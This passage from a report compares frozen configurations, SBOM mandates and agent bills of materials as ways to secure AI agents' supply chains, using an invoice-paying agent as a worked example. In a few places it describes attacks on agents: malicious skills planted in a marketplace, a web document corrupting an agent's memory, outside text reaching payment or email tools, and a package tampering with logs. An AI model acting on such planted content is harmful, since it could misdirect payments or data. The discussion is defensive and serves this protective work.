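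The FAA's June 2026 final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, gives less support to the case for a fixed configuration. It concludes that safety-critical systems need significant advances in assurance and certification, and it recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. The project also assessed run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a system in operation and a safer fallback can take over. The work ended in September 2024, before many of today's agents existed. Still, if a narrow model in a cockpit needs monitoring after approval, an agent that reads whatever suppliers send it probably does too.

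The report also seems to contradict the trade body's claim that current certification largely suits learned models. The FAA's roadmap partly reconciles the two. The FAA expects the regulations to be adequate, because they require only that a system does its job and that its failures are acceptably rare or mild, but it finds the detailed software guidance inadequate because that guidance relies on tracing.

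EASA has not yet finalized its binding rules. It proposed a general set in November 2025, and comments closed in March. As of September, the agency had not published its responses, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, reports that it would allow off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks can be.

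### A baseline for the invoice agent

The manufacturer would first identify the worst mistake the agent could make. If the agent can draw on the whole company account, one bad payment could ruin the company. With a limit of €20,000 per payment and €100,000 per day, a bad payment would be expensive, but the company would survive. The limits belong in the baseline because raising them would make a worse failure possible and require more evidence.

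The manufacturer also has to define the agent's job. It might decide that the agent handles invoices in English, German and Polish, in four file formats, from suppliers already in the ledger, and that anything else goes to a clerk. Without such limits, nobody could tell whether the test invoices were representative.

A baseline might then look like this:

| Item | What the manufacturer records |
|---|---|
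| Agent program | Version, hash and standing instructions, with memory cleared after each invoice |
| Hosted model | Exact model ID, sampling settings and retirement date, if the provider has announced one |
| Document classifier | Commit hashes for the weights and for any code that loads with them |
| Local MCP server | Hashes of the package and its dependencies, and the full text of every tool description |
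| Accounting skill | Hash of each file in the folder |
| File readers | A fixed set of packages, with a hash for each |
| Permissions | Ledger access, payment limits and permitted network addresses |
| Evidence | Test invoices, results, known faults and the name of the approver |

Automatic updating is off for everything the manufacturer holds, and the agent can no longer install a package in the middle of a task.

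The vendor's remote server for checking bank details doesn't fit a fixed configuration, because the manufacturer cannot freeze it. The manufacturer could ask for a copy to run on its own machine. Failing that, it could write a small program that sends the account number to the vendor and passes only "match" or "no match" to the model. The vendor's answer might still be wrong, but the vendor could no longer send the model any other text.

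### One change, from release to approval

Suppose the maker of the local MCP server releases version 2.5. The release notes list a corrected rounding error and "minor improvements". The agent keeps running baseline 7, which includes version 2.4, while an engineer examines the new release.

1. The engineer installs 2.5 on a test machine and opens a change request that names baseline 7 as the starting point.
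2. The engineer compares the two versions, including their dependencies and tool descriptions. Besides the rounding fix, 2.5 has a new tool that cancels payments, and the tool that lists purchase orders now includes closed ones.
3. The engineer considers whether the release makes a worse failure possible. The cancellation tool does, and the manufacturer has no use for it, so the engineer blocks it in the proposed configuration.
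4. The engineer looks for effects on parts that nobody edited. The accounting skill tells the model to match each invoice to an order on the list. With closed orders on the list, the model could match a duplicate invoice to an order that the company has already paid.
5. The engineer chooses which tests to repeat. Currency, matching and duplicate invoices all need new runs. The classifier's own tests do not, because the classifier finishes its work before the agent calls the server.
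6. The engineer runs 40 duplicate invoices ten times each, and the agent pays a duplicate in 6 of the 400 runs. The engineer adds a filter that removes closed orders before the model sees the list. The filter becomes part of the proposal, and the engineer runs the tests again.
7. A colleague who did none of this work reviews the results and approves them. The manufacturer records baseline 8, installs it between payment runs and keeps baseline 7 in case it has to go back.

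Step 4 catches a danger that a signature check or a vulnerability scan would have missed. Version 2.5 is genuine and contains no malicious code or known security flaw, but it is dangerous in combination with a skill that somebody else wrote.

Step 5 is much weaker than its aviation equivalent, because no tracing links show which of a language model's decisions a change could affect. A few new words in a tool description could affect any of them. It is safer to repeat every test that involves the model, but this is practical only if most of those tests are automated.

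### Retired models, urgent fixes and missing tools

One objection is that the manufacturer can't freeze the hosted model, which is the most important component. Dated model versions only partly solve this, because a provider such as Anthropic can still change the software around the weights. EASA's rule on keeping the same platform would not allow such a change without a new analysis. The manufacturer could run a set of test invoices every night to detect shifts in behaviour, but only after the agent had already been working with the change. If that is too risky, the manufacturer has to run a model on its own hardware.

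A model's retirement is easier to handle when the provider gives notice. The manufacturer can test the replacement while the old model is still available and switch once the new baseline is approved. But the provider sets the deadline, and a replacement may fail the tests only weeks before it.

Frozen components also miss security fixes. The FAA acknowledges a similar tension for frequently updated learned models. In-service data can reveal faults quickly, but developers must assure each update, which limits how often they can release one. The FAA wants assurance methods proportionate to each revision.

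For the invoice agent, this could mean agreeing on an urgent route in advance. If someone finds a serious flaw in a file reader, the manufacturer turns that reader off the same day and sends the affected files to a clerk. It then installs the corrected version after a short list of tests and completes the full analysis within, say, two weeks. The route works less well for the ledger server, because the agent cannot pay anyone without it. Freezing the configuration does have one security benefit, since a malicious update cannot load before review. Aviation's work on machine learning adds little on security, as the joint standard excludes it and EUROCAE's separate security report is still a draft.

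The objection that a fixed configuration makes an agent less useful is harder to answer. The invoice agent loses little, because its owner can predict nearly everything it will need, and the model can still choose which approved tools to use and in what order. But an agent that does open-ended research or programming may depend on finding tools that nobody anticipated. Its owner would struggle to define the job, let alone test a representative sample of it.

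Supporters can reply that only high-consequence deployments need a frozen configuration. Aviation regulators make similar distinctions. The FAA wants to gain early experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk than on airliners. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

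The manufacturer could use that principle to divide the work. One agent, free to install whatever it needs, would open unusual files and draft a payment record. A clerk would check the draft against the original invoice, and a frozen agent would make the payment. This works only if the clerk checks each draft carefully. If the clerk approves 300 drafts a day at a glance, the unfrozen agent is in effect deciding who gets paid. EASA warns in the same paper that just putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

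## What SBOM mandates require and how good the lists are

Keeping an inventory requires much less work from the manufacturer than maintaining a frozen baseline. The manufacturer only has to know what the agent contains, and nobody has to approve components in advance or stop them from changing.

For ordinary software, that inventory is the SBOM, which also records each component's version and maker. Nearly all SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical CycloneDX entry, for a package called facenet-pytorch. The entry gives the version (2.5.3), the licence (MIT) and a "package URL", a line of text that combines the registry, name and version so that software can look the package up.

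### Searching the list

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious file can take over any machine that opens it with a certain PDF library. The invoice agent's owner would use its SBOMs roughly like this:

1. A public vulnerability database publishes the library's name and the affected versions, 3.0 to 3.4.
2. The manufacturer searches its SBOMs and finds version 3.2 in the local MCP server and version 3.3 in a program that prints shipping labels. In both cases the library is a transitive dependency, meaning that another package brought it in.
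3. The makers of the two programs issue statements in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), which tells customers whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The label program writes PDFs but never reads them, so its maker declares it "not affected". The MCP server is "affected".
4. The manufacturer turns off the MCP server until a corrected version arrives and leaves the label program running.

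Without the lists, the manufacturer would have to ask every supplier and wait. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) reports that when a flaw in the React web framework exposed many websites to attack in December 2025, companies still had no dependable automatic way to find out whether they used React.

VEX only records someone else's conclusion. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) point out in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* that the format does not check whether a flaw matters, and that it moves this work from the customer to the producer.

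### The 2026 minimum elements

The current international baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on July 29, 2026, with 17 partner agencies, from 14 countries in all. It replaces a US list from 2021 and increases the number of data fields from seven to 17. It creates no legal duties of its own.

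| What the field describes | Kept from 2021, some with new names | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, generation context, tool name, tool version, SBOM version |
| Each component | Producer, name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

The hash is probably the most useful addition because it can reveal a swapped file. The signature covers the SBOM itself, but a signed list can still be wrong. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of the data as outside the scope of the minimum elements.

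CISA also says that an SBOM should now cover every component, including transitive dependencies. Under the 2021 version, an SBOM needed to list only top-level dependencies, the ones a program's developers chose themselves. If the author leaves out information, the SBOM should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. Every new version or update of the software needs a new SBOM.

Under the coverage rule, an SBOM should be complete enough that when it does not list a vulnerable component, the recipient can conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. A list that is 90 per cent complete fails this test, because the vulnerable component may be in the missing 10 per cent.

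Some of these provisions suit agents badly. An SBOM may leave out non-code files, although it may include ones that matter for security, such as configuration files. The accounting skill's instructions are ordinary text, so an SBOM could omit them and still meet the minimum, even though they determine how the agent matches invoices to orders. The hash field doesn't help much either, because CISA defines it for executable files.

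The generation context records when in the software's life someone made the list. CISA's general labels are "before build", "build" and "after build". It accepts more specific ones, so an author could write "during task" for the Python package that the agent installs halfway through a payment. But without an agreed label, another company's software would not check for it. It is also unclear whether the installation calls for a new SBOM, since CISA ties new SBOMs to new builds and releases, and the agent has changed without either.

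Cloud services pose a similar problem. CISA concedes that they change so often that issuing a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It suggests that producers offer snapshots through an API and leaves further rules for later. The manufacturer could request a snapshot from the bank-details vendor before each payment run, but the vendor might update its server a minute later. CISA leaves any extra fields for AI systems to separate guidance that it published with its G7 partners in May.

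### What the law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest mandate. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU. Under the timetable given by Reddypalle and colleagues, producers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities since September 11, 2026. The main duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 11, 2027.

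The Act requires less depth than CISA recommends. Its annex, which the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, calls for a machine-readable SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". A list of only those dependencies would have missed the PDF library in the example, because another package brought it in.

Customers may not see the list. According to the reference entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, producers do not have to publish their SBOMs and need only give them to market surveillance authorities that make a reasoned request. The manufacturer would have to negotiate for the MCP server's SBOM or trust the server's maker to do the searching. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published practical advice in October 2026 for smaller firms starting from nothing. The advice also covers threats to the SBOMs themselves.

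US rules for medical devices resemble aircraft certification more closely, because a regulator sees the SBOM before the product goes on sale. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to include an SBOM in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Makers must also submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after the sale.

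US policy on software that the government buys has moved away from uniform rules. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed form from each software producer attesting that it followed a set of secure development practices. The form covered the company's practices and did not list what was in a given product. On January 23, 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05) withdrew this requirement and left each agency to set its own based on its risks.

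Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that under M-26-05, agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and may require SBOMs from producers. OMB refers agencies to the 2025 draft of CISA's minimum elements for guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

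Wiley Rein reports that agencies that adopt contract terms for cloud providers should require an SBOM of the "runtime production environment" on request. This provision may matter more for agents than anything in the minimum elements, because it covers what is running now, while a build-time SBOM lists what the producer shipped. A company could put the same clause in its contract with the vendor of a remote MCP server.

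### Security or paperwork

Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* quotes OMB's complaint that the old duty "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". OMB argued that agencies had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also argued that the form had ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own software.

The complaint about the form could also apply to SBOMs, because a supplier can run a free tool, attach the resulting file to a contract and never look at it. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that all six tools in their study filled in every mandatory field in the SBOM formats. However, CycloneDX has only two such fields, the name of the format and its version. A nearly empty list can therefore pass a format check, which the researchers call an "illusion of completeness".

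In support of mandates, CISA argues that organisations now use far too much software to assess by hand, and that those with SBOMs respond to new vulnerabilities significantly faster. It gives no figures for this, so OMB's word "unproven" is fair to that extent.

A better argument for mandates is that only the producer has the information. Reddypalle and colleagues followed one popular plugin for Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software, through 153 versions. Its maintainers kept updating bundled libraries that they never listed in the plugin's metadata, so they evidently knew about the libraries, but users had no way to find out. Better tools for customers cannot recover information that the producer's build process discarded, so someone has to make the producer supply it.

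Both sides could accept a mandate that requires someone to check the list against the product. Without that check, producers can blame their tools for any missing component, as Reddypalle and colleagues warn, and at present they would often be right.

### How far the tools agree

The 2021 guidance asked SBOM recipients to tolerate mistakes. CISA has replaced that request because it thinks better technology now lets recipients expect accurate data. Recent studies give much less reason for confidence. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, a literature review by O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues (2025), found that researchers consistently view SBOM tools as often immature and incomplete.

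Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the largest of the recent comparisons. They used the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of six tools on 3,287 projects written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python, and collected 55,444 SBOMs. With the 2024 versions, two tools agreed on average on only 8 per cent of packages for C and C++, 13 per cent for Java and 10 per cent for Python. With the 2025 versions, the figures were 7, 9 and 8 per cent. Even the old and new versions of the same tool agreed on only about half of the packages.

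These averages make the better tools look worse than they are, because one of the six, scancode, agreed little with any of the others and lowered the average for every language. The best-matched pair agreed on 64 per cent of packages in Java projects.

The paper's accuracy test avoids this problem because it compares each tool's output with a list of the real dependencies. The researchers compiled that list for 100 Python projects from the project files and code, and checked it by hand. It contains 660 packages. GitHub's tool found 59 per cent of them but produced usable lists for only 36 projects. The tool cdxgen found 43 per cent, three others found between 12 and 24 per cent, and scancode found none.

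Zhou and colleagues tested two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, on projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and their results agreed perfectly, which seems to contradict the findings above. The difference is that every project in this test had a lock file, in which a package manager records the exact version of every package it has selected, including transitive dependencies. Many earlier studies gave the tools only the developers' own list of requirements, which often names a range of versions and leaves out transitive dependencies.

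The perfect score shows only that the tools can copy a good list correctly, because the researchers checked their output against the same lock file the tools had read. It doesn't show that the list matches the finished software. Lock files are also often missing. Of the 220 Python projects without one, the researchers could generate it automatically for only 42.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and also tried removing the lock files.

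| Tool | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found | Result without a lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% | JavaScript: nearly complete if installation works. Rust: 3% |
| Syft | 44% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% | Empty list |

The JavaScript scores are low partly because Syft and Trivy usually exclude development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test a program but do not ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the program needs to run and none of the 4,930 development packages. That list may be right for a customer, but the omission is serious for the producer because attackers also target build tools. Syft is also inconsistent, since it includes development packages for projects that use certain other package managers.

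The empty lists are harder to defend because Syft and Trivy gave no error or warning. A producer could deliver a valid but empty SBOM and believe it had complied with the law.

Prado and colleagues also checked the data fields and found that none of the three tools named a component's supplier, although this has been a minimum element since 2021. Only cdxgen supplied hashes, which are now a minimum element too. The tools sometimes gave the same package different names. In one project, "react-dom" was an alias for another package, "@hot-loader/react-dom". Two tools reported the alias and one reported the real name, so a search for the real name would find the package in only one of the three lists.

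These findings apply to particular versions of the tools and will soon be out of date. Zhou and colleagues got empty lists from both Syft and Trivy on JavaScript lock files, while Prado and colleagues got partial lists from slightly newer versions. The cause may last longer, because the SBOM formats specify how to record a dependency but not which dependencies to record.

### Files that no list mentions

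All of these studies compare an SBOM with a project's source code and its own dependency records. Reddypalle and colleagues instead checked whether each file in finished products was accounted for by any package record.

The researchers began with container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. In popular images based on the Debian and Ubuntu operating systems, an average of 30 per cent of files were missing from the package records, and no image had complete records. Most of these files are probably harmless. When the researchers kept only those that the program could reach as it ran, or that looked sensitive, about 1 per cent of all files remained.

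That 1 per cent included some serious problems, such as private keys in the image for a Jenkins build agent. An installation step had created the keys during the image build, so every copy had the same keys and an attacker could use them to impersonate a build machine. The keys are data, not code, so an SBOM could have left them out and still met the minimum elements.

Of the software the paper covers, plugins are the closest match to what agents load, because a host program loads them at run time and users often get them from a marketplace. In Jenkins plugins, the researchers found 648 copies of libraries with known vulnerabilities. A scanner that relied on SBOMs would have missed or misread 55 per cent of them. In 57 plugins, the metadata named one version of a library while the plugin contained another, so a search could miss a vulnerable plugin.

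Jenkins lets one plugin use another's code at run time, and this exposed 48 plugins to vulnerable libraries that they did not contain. An inventory of each plugin on its own would miss these links. The same could happen with an agent if a skill includes instructions to use a tool from somebody else's server.

Extensions for the code editor VS Code were worse documented. The researchers analysed 1,249 of them, and fewer than 2 per cent filled in the field meant for bundled packages. Most had merged their dependencies into a single compressed file, which makes the original packages very hard to identify. The researchers could identify undeclared packages in 187 extensions, and 1,259 of those packages had known vulnerabilities. Some extensions also contained their developers' session data and saved credentials from AI coding assistants.

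The problem persisted even under tighter central control. One software company with about 9,000 engineers used SBOM tools throughout the organisation, but its automated set-up scripts still downloaded programs from outside servers after the SBOMs had been made. Some of those servers no longer existed, so nobody could tell where the files had come from. The company then packaged the files properly and added a regular check for new ones.

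### False alarms

A complete list can still lead to mostly useless warnings. Zhou and colleagues gave accurate SBOMs for 16 projects to two vulnerability scanners, which reported 113 vulnerabilities. The researchers read the source code and could confirm only nine. In a Ruby project, for example, the scanners reported ten flaws in a large web library, but the project never loaded the parts that contained them.

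The scanners had matched package names and versions correctly. But an SBOM does not record whether a program uses the faulty part of a package, so the scanners could not take this into account. When the researchers checked whether each project called the vulnerable functions, the number of warnings fell from 113 to 42, and those 42 still included all nine confirmed problems. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed some real flaws. But a team will probably start to ignore warnings if it has to investigate a dozen to find one real problem.

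Checking function calls could give producers better grounds for a VEX statement. This is easiest where the vulnerability database names the faulty functions, as Go's does. In 12 Go projects, an automated check cut 121 warnings to 31. Most other databases describe the faulty code only in prose, so people have to do the work by hand.

The check would have to be more cautious for an agent. Analysts can follow an ordinary program's code to see which functions it calls, but they cannot predict which tools the invoice agent's model will choose. The maker of the local MCP server could therefore declare a flaw harmless if none of the server's tools can reach the faulty code, but not just because no agent has yet called a tool that can reach it.

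## The case for extending the bill of materials to agents

Even a perfect SBOM would describe only part of the invoice agent. It would list the code packages inside the local MCP server, but it could leave out the accounting skill and would have no field for the agent's payment limit. An agent bill of materials also lists an agent's models, prompts, skills, tool servers and permissions.

Such a list is useful because a manager can't sensibly approve an agent without knowing what it consists of, and an engineer can't patch a component without knowing that the agent contains it. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, an investigator has to establish which model, instructions and tools it was using that day before anyone can work out what went wrong.

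The best argument for an inventory may be that the other approaches need one too. A fixed baseline is an approved list of components. When a company that restricts its agents to approved sources withdraws an approval, it needs to know which agents already hold the component. A check at loading has to compare the component with some record of what it should be.

A company could use a bill of materials to check whether its agents had installed a malicious skill. In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on offer. A company that keeps every version of its bills of materials could search them for those 341 names. Without them, it would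 have to inspect every machine that runs an agent, and it might find no trace of a skill someone had since removed.

Allan Friedman, a former CISA official who did much to establish the SBOM, thinks few companies could run such a search. In *What's in your AI?* (2026), he argued that most organisations adopting AI are "flying blind", with limited visibility into the models, data, software and services behind their systems. Friedman has a professional interest in the subject, as he now advises organisations on software supply chains. One of them, Spice Labs, sponsored RedMonk's interview with him, *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026).

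### The G7 guidance

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain. It proposes 50 elements in seven clusters, on top of the fields in an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What the elements describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components, data flows and intended use |
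| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, training, limitations and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and measures such as uptime |

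The guidance is most thorough on models. A list should name each model's producer and version, give a hash of its weights or model file, and describe its lineage, such as an earlier model that the producer fine-tuned. The invoice agent's owner could fill in most of this for the document classifier. The owner has no file to hash for the hosted model, and the working group tells list authors in that position to enter "unknown". That entry is accurate, but the list then doesn't exactly identify the component that chooses every step the agent takes.

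The data-flow element suits agents fairly well. It covers how information moves between components, including the APIs of outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate with each other. The manufacturer would record that account numbers go to the bank-details vendor and that the vendor's replies come back to the model. An investigator could then see that an outside company can send text to the model.

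Tools get much less attention. "Tools used by the AI system" appears as one example of infrastructure software, in the same list as firmware and package managers. No element covers a tool's description, although the model acts on it, and none is specific to prompts or skills. The manufacturer could enter the accounting skill under "system components", but another company might reasonably leave it out.

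The working group states that its elements are not mandatory and create no requirements or standards, so the bank-details vendor could decline to supply any of them. Some countries may still require the same information under other laws.

The working group also considered adding an element for an AI system's level of autonomy but decided against it. It recognised that this could help people assess how much damage a compromise might do, particularly with agents, but noted that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety rules. The omission is understandable in a document that seven governments had to agree on, but it matters. Suppose the manufacturer has a second agent that uses the same model, skill and ledger server but only drafts payments for a clerk to make. The two agents could have nearly identical lists, and someone responding to a compromise would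 want to know at once which one can move money.

### What the research proposals record

Researchers have proposed several lists that would fill these gaps. Evaluations of these lists are at an earlier stage than those of ordinary SBOM tools, and some of the most impressive figures do not measure whether the lists are accurate.

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, produces a bill of materials for skills in the CycloneDX format, so a company could load it into software that already handles SBOMs. The tool also writes a lock file that records each skill's trust score and security analysis result. Bhardwaj tested the tool on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, of 96.15 per cent, which means it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. This test of the scanner doesn't show whether the bill of materials includes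 every skill an agent has.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers the whole agent. Chu released a format for an agent bill of materials, a program that checks whether a file follows the format, and 12 tests. As with ordinary SBOMs, a list can pass the format check and still be false.

Two kinds of entry would be especially useful in a bill of materials for the whole agent. One is a hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. A reviewer could use it to detect a change in the wording even if the company keeps the text secret. The other is a certificate for a hosted model, in which the provider signs a statement of what it is serving. The customer would still have to trust the provider, but could hold it to that statement.

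Neither entry shows how the parts connect. AgentFlow, an analysis tool from Wang and colleagues, graphs an agent program's dependencies from its source code. In their example, one agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email if someone approves. A plain list would show two agents and two tools. The graph also shows that text from a web page could reach the email tool through the handoff, and that this path includes an approval step.

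Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three other tools on 100 projects. AgentFlow analysed 98 of them and reported 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. Cisco's tool reported 141 components and 22 relationships. Trusera's tool reported 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or relationships. By these counts, AgentFlow finds more of an agent's structure, but the counts don't measure how much of what it finds is correct.

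AgentFlow also flags places where a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, and a separate audit of these warnings gives some idea of its accuracy. The researchers confirmed 73 of the 100 warnings they checked. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. Some of these agents attached their tools at run time, so the source code did not show the connection.

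*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) starts instead from what an agent is allowed to do. It refers to existing SBOMs for the software and adds the agent's level of autonomy, the scope of its credentials, the logs it keeps, the permissions of each tool and the actions that need human approval. This supplies the element that the G7 left out. The manufacturer could use such a list to tell its paying agent from its drafting agent.

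Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and tested the lists against 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. The lists had the fields needed to identify every applicable risk category. Lists resembling an SBOM had the necessary fields for 10.5 per cent of these categories, and lists resembling an AI bill of materials had them for 20.9 per cent. The gap is not surprising, because the researchers designed their fields with these risks in mind.

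Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the lists, such as removing an approval step or widening a tool's permissions, and their comparison program identified all 33. This result is limited because they made the changes to the lists and not to running agents. If an engineer removes the invoice agent's approval step and forgets to update the list, the program will not detect the change. They acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

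Their findings on logging may matter more in practice. They scored each agent out of 100 on how well its records would let someone reconstruct an incident. Coding agents had the highest average, 34.6, and agents that retrieve documents had the lowest, 21.0.

### A list for the invoice agent

The manufacturer could combine these proposals into one list. The version below is for the original agent, which is free to install a package during a task.

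| Entry | What the manufacturer can record, with a hash where there is a file or text | What only the supplier can vouch for | What is unknown until the task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text | Nothing, since the manufacturer wrote it | Nothing |
| Hosted model | Model ID and settings, with the hash of the weights marked "unknown" | Which weights are behind the ID, and how the provider trained them | Changes in the software around the weights |
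| Document classifier | Weights and any code that loads with them | Training data and the languages it covered | Nothing |
| Local MCP server | Package, dependencies and tool descriptions | How its maker built the package | Which tools the model calls |
| Bank-details server | Web address, and the tool descriptions on the day of listing | Version of the code and its dependencies | Descriptions and code at each call |
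| Accounting skill | Every file in the folder | How the consultancy wrote and tested it | Whether the model opens it, and which files |
| File-reading package | Nothing | Nothing yet | Name, version, hash and source |
| Permissions | Ledger access, payment limits and approval points | Nothing | Which permissions the agent uses |
| Data flows | Invoice text to the model provider, account numbers to the vendor | What each company does with the data | Any new address that the agent contacts |

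The evidence is weakest for the hosted model and the bank-details server, which probably affect where the money goes more than any other components do.

The row for the file-reading package is hard to fill in because the manufacturer doesn't know, when it writes the list, whether there will be one. The manufacturer should enter "unknown" and add that the agent may install packages.

The bill of materials for an agent with long-term memory would also need an entry for that memory. Chu describes how a malicious document found during a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. Someone investigating that behaviour would need to know what was in the memory and when each item arrived.

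### When the agent fetches something new

The main objection to an agent bill of materials is that it goes out of date as soon as the agent fetches something. If the manufacturer completes its list on Monday and the agent installs a package on Tuesday, the list becomes wrong even though nobody was careless and the agent did what its owner built it to do.

The French technology publication LeMagIT reported a broader version of this criticism from the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Summit Europe*, held in Prague in October 2026. Speakers there considered the SBOM controls in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already obsolete because of the massive use of generative AI. That goes too far for components that an owner chooses in advance, since an ordinary SBOM would still help the manufacturer find a faulty PDF library in its ledger server. But the speakers have a good case where an agent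 chooses its own components. The Act puts the SBOM duty on the producer, who could not have listed a package that the agent discovered at run time.

Friedman's position in November was more moderate. Schleifer's *Software Transparency Is Changing* (2026), a page introducing a podcast interview, lists topics including why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning, how AI complicates that knowledge, and what organisations should do with SBOM data once they have it. The G7 working group likewise warns that a list alone is not enough and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This advice is sensible but doesn't meet the objection, because a scanner that reads the list will miss any package added after the list was made.

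A better reply is to write a list during each run. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials*, built software that does this for secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data. It records a model's state before loading, during the run and afterwards. It also intercepts the packages that a program imports and looks them up in vulnerability databases. In a simulated facility running a model that predicts cancer outcomes, the software matched vulnerabilities with 96.2 per cent precision and achieved 98.7 per cent "reproducibility fidelity". These figures may not carry over to agents, which are far less predictable than a standard medical analysis, but the same kind of interception should catch the invoice agent's new package.

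A bill of materials can usefully distinguish the skills an agent has from those it uses. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a bill of materials for each run that records which skills the agent could see, which it activated and which the system excluded, along with their versions and sources. The software could write this record as the agent works, or someone could assemble it afterwards from logs that share the same identifiers. Xia and colleagues derived this and other designs from a review of 36 agent systems and 51 papers. The full record is a proposal, but parts of it exist. Snowflake's Cortex Agents, for example, already record the selected skill, its input and its result.

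In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record for a whole piece of work, such as a code change (their main example) or a support case. The record uses hashes to identify the logs of every agent session involved, and has fields for the tools, the policies the agent received, the person responsible and any human reviewers. It can also list both the model the agent requested and the model that answered, which would help when a name such as "chat-latest" refers to different models over time.

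For one payment by the invoice agent, such a list might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for invoice 4418 |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model used | The ID in the agent's settings, and the ID that the provider returned |
| Skills installed | Accounting, payment reminders, tax returns |
| Skills opened | Accounting, with the hash of each file that the model read |
| Tools called | List purchase orders, check bank details and make payment, with a hash of each description |
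| Packages installed | One file reader, with its version, hash, registry and time of installation |
| Human approval | None, because the payment was below the limit |

Suppose the registry announces three weeks later that this version of the file reader was stealing passwords. The deployment list doesn't include the package, but the run lists show that the agent installed it for 11 of the 6,000 invoices it handled in that time. The manufacturer therefore knows which machines to examine first and which passwords to change. The same search works for a faulty skill. If the consultancy admits that a recent version matched some invoices wrongly, the manufacturer can review only the payments for which the model opened that version.

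The run list can't undo the theft, though. The package has already run by the time anyone reads the entry, and stopping it would have required a check before it loaded. A malicious package might also tamper with the record, so Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping the logs out of the agent's reach. They also point out that a signature reveals editing but doesn't prevent deletion.

Like a signed SBOM, the record can still be incomplete or wrong. The fields for models and tools are optional in Kainan and Hershman's format, so a record could pass the format check without listing either. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing packages. Their paper describes the design but does not report any use of it in operation.

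Even an accurate record can't establish what caused a mistake. If the log shows that the model read the accounting skill and then paid a duplicate invoice, the skill's instructions may have caused the error, or the model may not have followed them. Xia and colleagues treat these records only as evidence that a skill and an outcome occurred together, and they warn that incomplete records can create false assurance. When they compared eight existing systems with their recommended design, they found 15 shortfalls or undocumented features, 14 of which concerned evidence and feedback. A company that wants run lists today will probably have to build much of the recording system itself.

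## The case for controlling which dependencies may be fetched

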